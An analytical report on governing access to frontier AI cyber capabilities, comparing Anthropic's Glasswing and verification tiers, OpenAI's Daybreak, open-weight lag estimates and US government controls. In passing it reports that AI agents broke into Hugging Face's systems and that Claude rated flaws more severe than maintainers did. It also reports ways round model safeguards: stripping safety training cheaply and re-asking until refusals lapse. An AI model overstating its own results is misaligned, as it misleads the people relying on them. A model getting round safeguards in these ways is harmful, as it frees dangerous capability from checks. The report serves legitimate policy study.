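# Institutions that combine AI safety governance with impartial access

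## What safety governance and impartial access each require

Managed access means giving an AI capability only to approved users, under conditions, while the provider can monitor their use and cut them off. AI companies and governments have adopted it because the most capable systems now help with work, such as finding flaws in software, that can protect or harm people depending on who does it. An institution that manages access has to keep dangerous users out and let legitimate users in without favouring the rich, the well connected or the provider's own country. It can do one of these well and fail at the other. A company that admits only its ten biggest customers may see hardly any misuse but still treat everyone else unfairly, while a public body that admits everyone treats applicants equally but does nothing to keep dangerous users out.

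### Dual-use capability and the host's advantage

A dual-use capability can serve protective or scientific work but can also serve serious harm. For example, when developers repair a security flaw, they sometimes publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. In the meantime, both defenders and attackers can read the code to learn what is vulnerable. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such corrections to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A Firefox engineer might want the same demonstration when deciding which fix to rush out.

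Biology has the same problem. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that current models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A vaccine researcher with a failing experiment needs that help, but so would somebody trying to grow a dangerous pathogen, and the two might type much the same question. Providers therefore often want to know who is asking as well as what they are asking.

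Whether a provider can act on that knowledge depends on how it supplies the model. A host keeps the model on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The publisher of an open-weight model releases its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) for anyone to download and run, and has none of these powers over downloaded copies.

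The copy keeps its safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but this training is easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Removing the training is sometimes unnecessary. In the tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

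Hosting a model lets the host control access, but a careless host may not check anyone. A host that has been too lenient can still tighten its rules later, which a developer can't do after publishing the model's weights.

### From staged release to access governance

OpenAI made an early attempt at restraint in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English. In February it published a small version and withheld the full one, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. The staged release gave OpenAI time to look for misuse, but it lost control of each version once that version was published.

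Developers of open-weight models still use the method. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. Lee's report, published at the end of October, describes the same model attacking Firefox.

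Staged release governs when people get a model. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", which governs how they get it. Older texts use this term for managed access. In Toh and Jain's summary, the developer offers a capability through an interface it controls, so it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access.

By 2024 there were enough of these arrangements that Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson proposed a research field for them, "model access governance", in their paper *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*. The field covers which groups should have what style of access to which parts of a model, and under what circumstances. An outside auditor might need to retrain the model or inspect its weights, while a member of the public needs only a chat window.

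Kembery and colleagues describe harm from access that is either too loose or too tight. Loose access makes safeguards easier to break, spreads unsecured copies that nobody can recall, and leaves governments unaware of who is using what. If access is too tight, useful applications are lost, safety research is delayed, and fewer people make the decisions about AI. In their example, a developer forbids users to retrain its model, so people who speak a language the model handles badly lose a way to improve it. They concede that there was little evidence on the size of any of these effects, and they wanted companies to publish their criteria for widening, narrowing and refusing access.

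Toh and Jain's paper offers a rule for setting the level, the principle of proportionate access. The more capable and autonomous a system is, and the more harm it could do, the narrower and more conditional access to it should be, with some loosening for systems that have proved safe. They divide systems into three tiers:

- Anyone may download a deliberately limited model for learning, and may use it anonymously.
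- Researchers and businesses get stronger systems for exploration, and have to register, identify themselves and accept monitoring as capability rises.
- Frontier systems, the most capable of the day, stay on controlled servers, where vetted organisations use them and the host logs what they do.

Toh and Jain rate each system on four axes: capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any one axis indicates, so a developer cannot get a powerful model into the bottom tier by calling it educational. In the mathematical version, breadth of access is a number between 0 (nobody) and 1 (anonymous download for everyone). Its ceiling never rises as capability, autonomy or stakes increase, and reaches 0 at the level of capability beyond which they think nobody should build.

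Every variable in that ceiling describes the system rather than the applicant, so the formula sets how restricted access should be but not who should get it. For the top tier, Toh and Jain list legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, but they do not work out how to weigh these or what an organisation can do if it does not qualify.

### What makes access impartial

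Access is impartial when an institution admits applicants by stated criteria that bear on risk and need, and applies those criteria equally to everyone, regardless of nationality, wealth or ties to the provider. An impartial institution can still refuse many applicants, but it cannot reject a sound applicant for being foreign or admit a doubtful one for being an investor. Nationality is a difficult case because governments tend to treat it as evidence of risk in itself. Under this definition, an institution cannot refuse applicants for their nationality alone, but it can refuse a particular applicant on evidence that a hostile intelligence service controls them.

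Impartial access is easy to confuse with open access, equal pricing and equitable access. Open access has no admission test. Equal pricing means that all users pay the same, but the provider can still hand-pick them. Equitable access means that people with fewer resources can in practice use what they are entitled to. Some of them may need extra help to do so, which impartial access does not provide.

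Suppose a programme admits any organisation that passes an independent security audit, and the audit costs $30,000. The audit addresses a real risk, because thieves could reach the model through a user with poor security. The same rule applies to a national bank and a rural clinic, but the bank can easily pay, while the cost deters the clinic from applying at all, so the clinic does not appear in the figures on refusals. Dropping the audit would be unsafe, but if somebody else paid for the clinic's audit, access would be equitable at the same standard of safety.

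Money and connections also affect who can use ordinary AI services. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) expect shortages of energy and network capacity to lead providers to ration access by price tier, subscription, region and institutional affiliation. They observed that universities reach AI services over faster network routes than private users do. They argue that people on low incomes will fall further behind, and that the European Union's AI Act gives them no right of access, since it places duties on providers without requiring them to offer AI to everyone at an affordable price. They want access to become a civil right. Their argument is strongest for everyday tools, and it would not settle who should be allowed to use a system that writes working attacks on a browser.

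### Admission and allocation

Institutions often merge vetting, which decides whether an applicant is safe to admit, with allocation, which decides who goes first when there is too little computing power or staff time for everyone who passed. Vetting applies a threshold that any number of applicants can meet, whereas allocation ranks them for a limited number of places. Evidence about identity, purpose and security bears on safety, while evidence of urgency or public benefit bears on priority. Once everyone in the queue is safe, a lottery would be a reasonable way to choose among them.

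When an institution makes safety and access decisions together, a refused applicant cannot tell whether the institution considers it dangerous or merely unimportant, so it doesn't know whether to fix something or wait. Combining the decisions also lets a provider present a commercial preference as caution, or rush the safety checks for a customer it wants to keep. Organizations that publish model weights avoid this problem because users supply their own hardware.

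Institutions of this kind differ in who decides on access. The developer may decide, as in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, or a government may, as with the United States' export-control directive of June 2026. Toh and Jain compare the options for assigning systems to tiers, and much of their comparison also applies to admitting users. In their comparison, developers are fast but nobody checks their work, and legal thresholds have authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body.

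Access also depends on the admission criteria, whether applicants can read them before applying, and the controls on admitted users, such as logging or a ban on passing the capability to others. Recourse matters most to people who have been refused or suspended. It covers whether they can obtain reasons, correct an error, and appeal to someone other than the person who made the decision. Kembery and colleagues touch on this when they ask governments to consider how to help people who lose access they had relied on. Finally, somebody has to pay for the vetting and computing, and people who cannot pay their share are left out, often without ever applying.

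### The case against gates

Restricting access to a model gives power to whoever controls that access. Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that their tiers manage this problem without removing it. Open weights spread the power more widely. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so that no data goes back to the developer, and can adapt it to a language or trade that the developer ignored. The developer cannot later change the model or take it away. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* credits this kind of control, and the ability to audit and modify a model, with driving adoption. Outsiders can study a published model without anyone's permission, and AISI, which warns about the risks of open weights, uses them for some of its own safety research. Open release also prevents favouritism,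 since anyone can get the model without applying.

Open-weight models can also be used for defense. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for others to download, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos has the stronger argument. As an AI company, Hugging Face has the expertise to use a model against an intruder at short notice, so its experience is a poor guide to how a hospital would fare.

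The practical objection to restricting access, that someone will soon publish a model similar to the restricted one, is harder to answer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. For cyber skills alone, Barry estimated in October that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

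Other estimates range from two to ten months, and much of the spread comes from the choice of test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on a set that included unpublished tests and found it about eight months behind. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was about two months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. A likely reason is that developers of open models tune them harder to the well-known public tests.

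The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. The research group Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin, which gave an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. When it required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The lag also varies by task. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking exercises and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks against a whole network. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates for open models, puts the difference in performance at 3%, but a gap in scores cannot be converted into time.

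The measurements also disagree on the trend. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell from a range of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to a range of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, from 3 months to 4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could reach 9 months as chip controls have more effect and American companies make it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs. This is a projection, and Raschka's figure of 93 days for the leading Chinese model gives it little support so far.

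A gate on a given capability therefore probably protects for three to eight months, though an average can mislead about any particular advance. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch notes that companies keep some of their best models unreleased, which would make the true lag longer than the measured one. However, the testing company Vals compared a restricted OpenAI model with an open DeepSeek model on simulated break-ins, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED report, says they met about 81% and 73% of goals respectively. In the harder of two scenarios the gap was wider, with the OpenAI model meeting 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model 21. An attempt cost two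 or three dollars with the DeepSeek model and at least 17 with OpenAI's. These figures all measure cyber or general ability and may be a bad guide to biology.

Even a lag of a few months is useful. AISI treats it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards, and each new frontier model starts a new period of preparation. A hospital without access gets no such time, because it first encounters the capability when everyone has it, including attackers. Delaying access does almost as much harm as refusing it. If the hospital appeals and wins after three months, it has lost most of the head start, or nearly all of it on Raschka's figure.

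## Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for cyber defenders

Whether a hospital gets that head start has depended mostly on Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have models that can find flaws in software and write attacks on them, and both run programmes that give defenders more of this ability than the public gets. Anthropic began by choosing a few dozen organisations and giving them a model that it withheld from everyone else, while OpenAI took applications and checked who the applicants were. By December 2026 Anthropic was taking applications too, and the two programmes looked much alike.

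### Promoting, managing and denying access

A 2025 report gave developers a framework for decisions like these. Under this framework, called differential access, developers arrange access so that defenders gain more from a capability than attackers do. The report criticises developers for looking mainly at how criminals might misuse a capability, without asking which defenders could handle it safely. Some defenders then go without tools that would help them.

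The report sets out three options for developers. A developer can promote access to a low-risk capability by publishing the model, or by subsidising defenders and offering them early use. For moderate-risk capabilities, it can manage access by checking customers' identities and controlling in detail what each customer may do. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give an ordinary criminal the abilities of state hackers, it can deny access by default and admit only a few defenders, after rigorous vetting and under continuous monitoring.

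The report grades defenders on maturity (how securely they can use a powerful tool) and criticality (how much other people depend on them). Maturity affects the risk of giving a defender access and criticality reflects the need for it, so a developer could base impartial criteria on the two. Applicants that are critical but immature, such as a hospital with a single overworked IT manager, are the difficult cases. The report generally expects defenders to be more mature the more capable the model is, which would leave that hospital among the last to get access. One of its example schemes avoids this problem by having the owner of a very capable model keep it in-house and stage test attacks on other organisations' systems, so that they learn their weaknesses without using the model themselves.

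### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its first members included Nvidia, Google and, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026), Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. They got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. Anthropic says the initial group had roughly 50 members, but Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), published a week after the launch, put the number at about 40.

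On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. The company estimates that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members are vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code many other organisations run. Others work in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors that had little presence in the first group.

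This is a sensible way to allocate scarce places, because fixing a flaw in Windows protects everyone who runs it, while fixing a flaw in a hospital's own booking system protects only that hospital. But the 100 million figure measures need and doesn't show whether an applicant is safe. Anthropic doesn't explain how it makes the estimate or how it chooses among the organisations that would pass. A regional hospital could never reach the figure, however well run it was.

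As a separate safety condition, each new member has to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets the model. The June announcement doesn't list those requirements or mention an application form or an appeal. Anthropic says it prepared the expansion with the US government, the security industry, open-source maintainers and its existing partners.

Glasswing is closest to denying access by default, since organisations outside the group could not use the model at all. But its membership also resembles an example that the 2025 report lists under managed access, in which the developer convenes a small trusted group of "keystone defenders". Glasswing had about 200 members in June, when Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models as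 capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so most of those defenders could not wait long for access.

Anthropic has funded Claude credits for defenders outside the group. One programme offers up to $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States, according to Hoodline (2026), which cites a report by GovTech. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each and get weekly technical training, and the programme reserves some places for larger ones that support critical infrastructure. The training matters because an office without security staff can't do much with credits alone. If every award were for the full $100,000, though, the fund would cover only 150 of the country's tens of thousands of governments. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a further $35 million in credits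 in August for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. These schemes belong under promoting access, and they are the part of Anthropic's work closest to equitable access.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Organisations that Anthropic hasn't chosen as partners can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic had started the programme by May 2026 for security professionals whose legitimate work kept triggering Claude's safeguards, which block requests that look like hacking. In July, Anthropic described the programme as free to join and limited to the Opus and Sonnet models. In October, it split the programme into three tiers and added its Mythos models, so applicants could request a class of model previously reserved for its chosen partners.

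The table lists the tiers as of early December, according to *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page on the rules.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and the writing of exploits (working attacks) | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
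| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

Everyone must verify their identity. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Defense Access also describe their work and attest that they protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December Anthropic requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer allows long-lived keys.

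Red Team Access has stricter requirements. The organisation must attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and limits outgoing network traffic, and it must show that it does this work professionally. A testing firm can show this with a recognised accreditation, membership of an international body of incident responders, or public credit for discovering a recent flaw. A small firm without any of these can instead provide a year-old business registration, public information about its services, evidence of two certified testers and a redacted piece of recent work. This alternative is well designed because it still requires evidence that the firm is a real tester, without making a small business buy an accreditation first.

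The security controls mostly rely on the applicant's word. This is cheaper than the independent audit in the earlier example of the bank and the clinic, but it makes theft easier if the applicant is careless. Anthropic also enforces some rules by software. For example, if an organisation exceeds its limit of users in the higher tiers, all its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose the extra access until it is back within the limit.

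Anthropic normally records what admitted members ask the model so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock cloud service can currently join the programme only with an exemption, which they ask their account team about. Anthropic doesn't publish the test for an exemption, and large customers are more likely to have an account team to ask. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

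Members may use the access only on their own systems unless Anthropic approves a service for clients. In an approved "managed service", a security firm's staff run Claude for a client, who receives a report or repaired code without prompting the model. This could be the most realistic way for the hospital with one IT manager to benefit. The hospital would have to pay the firm but would not have to pass the checks itself.

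An applicant rejected for one tier keeps any lower tier it qualified for and can reapply after seven days with better evidence. Applicants can't appeal to anyone outside the team that made the decision. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A firm that uploaded the wrong certificate can soon correct the mistake, but reapplying does little for a firm that Anthropic distrusts for reasons it hasn't given.

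The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed general grounds for refusal. Anthropic might refuse an organisation if its main business fell outside cyber defence or if Anthropic couldn't confirm its identity. Anthropic would be more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It would also consider the legal environment an organisation works in, and the risk that somebody could divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access. The risk of compelled access matters most for impartiality. A government that can force local companies to share their tools is a real risk, but if Anthropic applies the test to whole countries, it comes close to refusing people for their nationality. It was unclear from the page whether Anthropic would apply the test that way. By December, the page no longer included the grounds for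 refusal, although its lists of evidence had grown longer.

Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the most permissive tier, without needing new approval for the models they already had. Anthropic never published in full the criteria it used to select those members. New applicants go through an in-depth review that Anthropic conducts with the US government, and they must show what work they can't do with Red Team Access. Defense Access and Red Team Access are clear examples of managed access, but Specialized Access is closer to denial by default, because most operators of critical infrastructure don't qualify merely by operating it.

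### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started by taking applications for access when it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to OpenAI, the programme used automated identity checks so that individuals would meet fewer refusals in security work, and gave more permissive models to a limited set of partner organisations. In April it added tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained further for security work, at the top. Axios contrasted this with Glasswing because OpenAI was responding to similar risks by trying to widen defensive use while keeping criminals out.

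In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak, its suite of security products. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that Daybreak Blue is for defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to an intrusion. Daybreak Red covers more advanced defensive work and offensive testing. The change addressed a grievance among defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models because the companies were struggling to give defenders what they needed without passing it to hackers.

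An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and on a paid plan. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in, and at least one other secure way to sign in. The applicant then goes through identity verification, though completing all the steps doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to meet these conditions. The conditions make it harder for a thief to take over an approved account, but users may have to buy a key, and a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

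Organisations apply through an administrator and may have to describe their security team, the work they have in mind and the account they will use. OpenAI judges them on identity and trust, risk, intended use, and their ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor concerns priority rather than safety, so OpenAI is combining allocation with vetting. A company that protects thousands of clients will do much better on it than a clinic that protects only itself. OpenAI doesn't say how much each factor counts. It says that buying its products or signing a contract doesn't guarantee admission, which is a useful rule against favouring the rich, as long as OpenAI keeps to it.

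The access that approval gives depends on the model. The table below shows the arrangement at the end of November. "Standard" means that the model refuses the same requests as it would from any member of the public, and "reduced" means that it refuses fewer security requests.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
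| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard | Standard, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

Much of this complexity comes from GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI classed as having critical cyber capability. OpenAI launched it to Daybreak customers on 3 September, ahead of a wider release, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported. Ordinary subscribers can now use Astra with the standard safeguards. On 21 November, Blue members still had the same safeguards as the public, and OpenAI said it was working on extending reduced refusals to them. By 30 November it had done so only for Blue users inside an organisation that also held Red approval,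 so a freelance researcher with Blue still uses Astra with the standard safeguards.

OpenAI does not accept applications for Red from individuals, but it says that some may get access as an exception. This is a weakness in an otherwise orderly scheme. If there is no public way to request an exception, people who know someone at OpenAI are more likely to get one, regardless of the quality of their work.

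Members must turn on reduced refusals for each request or project. They may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell the access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI refers organisations that serve customers to a separate partner programme. If a defensive request is still blocked, the member can send the details to the support desk. The rules describe no appeal for applicants who are refused admission.

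Blue is managed access in the 2025 report's sense, as are the two lower tiers of Anthropic's programme. Red is stricter managed access. OpenAI comes close to denying access to GPT-6 Cyber by default, because it vets an organisation again even after admitting it to Red.

### What happened to the 10,000 flaws

Anthropic's main claim for Glasswing is that within weeks its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. The figure comes from Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners and Anthropic counted the flaws themselves. Anthropic doesn't say who graded the severity, and it gives no total for how many flaws have been fixed.

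Anthropic does give some examples. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the model's false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with an older Claude model. Anthropic withheld the rest because software makers conventionally wait about 90 days before disclosing a flaw, so that users have time to update. This reason was good in May but weakens every month.

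The figures for open-source software are separate and easier to check. Anthropic itself had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Six outside security firms, helped in a few cases by Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, about 62% of those assessed, were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Only the count of 75 bears on patching rates, and it does not show how many of the 10,000 were patched.

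Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by the same date and knew of 97 patches, according to the dashboard text that Coopersmith copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). By 2 November, the dashboard showed 5,087 reports across 680 projects, and 629 patches. Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws, though that was double the earlier share of about 6%.

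The dashboard also lists 37,966 "candidates". Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced, before anyone has looked at it. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94.2% of those to be real. This rate somewhat overstates the results because it includes bugs that other people had already reported and bugs that the maintainer probably won't fix.

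VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, has compared these totals with the public ledger in which Anthropic records individual findings. In September its researcher Patrick Garrity found 202 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) also reports that Claude exaggerates severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The flaws with two ratings may not be typical, but the gap is large and makes the partners' figure of 10,000 less credible.

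By November the gap between the two counts had widened. Garrity found 217 fixes in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 629. He also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Infosecurity Magazine published *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck competes for the same security teams' attention, so it has some interest in an unflattering comparison, but it used Anthropic's own records, and anyone can repeat the count.

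Some of the delay is understandable. Anthropic said in May that many reports were still inside the 90-day window and that it had probably missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. It also admitted that the reports were adding to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low in severity.

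### Whether non-members benefit

The best argument for a small group like Glasswing is that outsiders benefit without using the model. When a member repairs widely used code, everyone who installs the repair is safer. Anthropic argues that fixes in its partners' code reduce the risk for billions of people. Firefox users, for example, get the repairs to the browser with their next update. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website, and the maintainers have patched it.

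The argument is much weaker for private code. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed software only where Anthropic has authorisation to examine it. Scanning at Microsoft will not find flaws in a scheduling system that a hospital's own staff wrote, or in control software that a water company gets from a small supplier outside the programmes. The hospital and the water company need either direct access or a security firm that has access and will do the work for them.

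A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic points out that a fix it counts as "patched upstream" may not have reached many users. Attackers can work backwards from a published fix, as in Lee's Firefox tests, so a surge in patches can leave people who update slowly more exposed. This surge has already begun. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a maker of security products, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A bank can test and install them within days, but the hospital's IT manager has five times as much to do and no extra help. Anthropic rightly advises network defenders to test and install patches faster, but the organisations that most need this advice will find it hard to follow.

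Some benefits reach only members and their customers. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Membership also has commercial value for companies that sell security. ArmorCode, which helps companies decide which security problems to fix first, publicised its admission to the Cyber Verification Program, and its chief product officer told SecurityBrief that its teams could now reason about attacks as deeply as an adversary. A competitor still waiting for approval can't make the same claims. This advantage is easier to justify in the Cyber Verification Program, where competitors can read the requirements and apply, than it was in Glasswing, where Anthropic chose the members. Agreements among rival firms can also raise antitrust questions.

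Open-source maintainers outside the group, many of them volunteers, have to spend time reading the reports, including false ones. In October Anthropic released a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan of their own project. They get findings without having to pass the cyber checks, much like the 2025 report's idea of testing as a service, but they have to sort real flaws from false alarms themselves. The $35 million in credits can pay for Claude to draft repairs, but a person who knows the project still has to decide whether a repair is safe to release, and Anthropic identifies human time as the bottleneck.

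The argument for admitting software vendors first holds up for popular software that updates itself, such as browsers, but is much weaker for the old or bespoke systems that hospitals and utilities often run. It can justify giving Microsoft a place before a clinic, but a clinic with flaws in its own systems still needs some way to find them.

### Criteria and countries

Glasswing fell well short of what Kembery and colleagues asked for on published criteria. Anthropic disclosed the kind of harm it was worried about and its rough size, but not the security requirements or why it admitted one qualifying organisation ahead of another. The Cyber Verification Program does far better on evidence but is still vague about how Anthropic weighs a country's laws. OpenAI publishes detailed rules on who may use which model, but only a short list of factors for deciding whom to approve.

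Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone, and that it planned to widen Glasswing and the verification programme in the meantime. This explains why the group was small, but not why applicants couldn't see the requirements, since publishing a rule about background checks or secure sign-in would do little to help a criminal. OpenAI's approach was to verify more people, and it has had identity checks for individuals since February.

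Glasswing's early membership was also heavily American, at least among the members named in the press. A European power company could reasonably have complained that Amazon was getting months of warning about flaws that might affect its own systems too. Anthropic responded with the June expansion and said it meant to extend the programme's geographical reach much further. BT, the British telecoms company, gained access that month, according to Baldock's *BT takes shelter under Anthropic's Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. The places went to organisations in more than 15 countries, but Anthropic didn't publish how many went to each, so most may still have gone to American organisations.

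In October Anthropic said it was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Applicants can now enter the two lower tiers without being selected, which resolves much of the early complaint, but the complaint still applies to the top tier, Specialized Access. If a foreign power grid operator wants this access to test its own defences, Anthropic reviews the application with the US government and sets no target for how long the review will take.

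## The United States government's control over early access

In June 2026, the US government began to shape who could use the most capable models. Within four weeks it announced a voluntary scheme for examining new models before anyone else, barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and asked OpenAI to limit a release to customers that officials had approved. In August it finished a framework for handling such cases but has refused to publish it.

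### The order and the directive

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it.

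The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to find out whether its model is covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other organisations. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", which get the model early. The order lists secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure as the aims of early access, but gives no criteria for choosing partners. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that isn't chosen can't use the order to challenge the decision.

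Another part of the order is closer to equitable access. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to help operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the kind of defenders the company programmes tend to reach last. The order provides no money for their access.

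Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, quotes the letter. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, three days before the order. The government feared that adversaries could exploit a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, but Anthropic disagreed with the government about the flaw.

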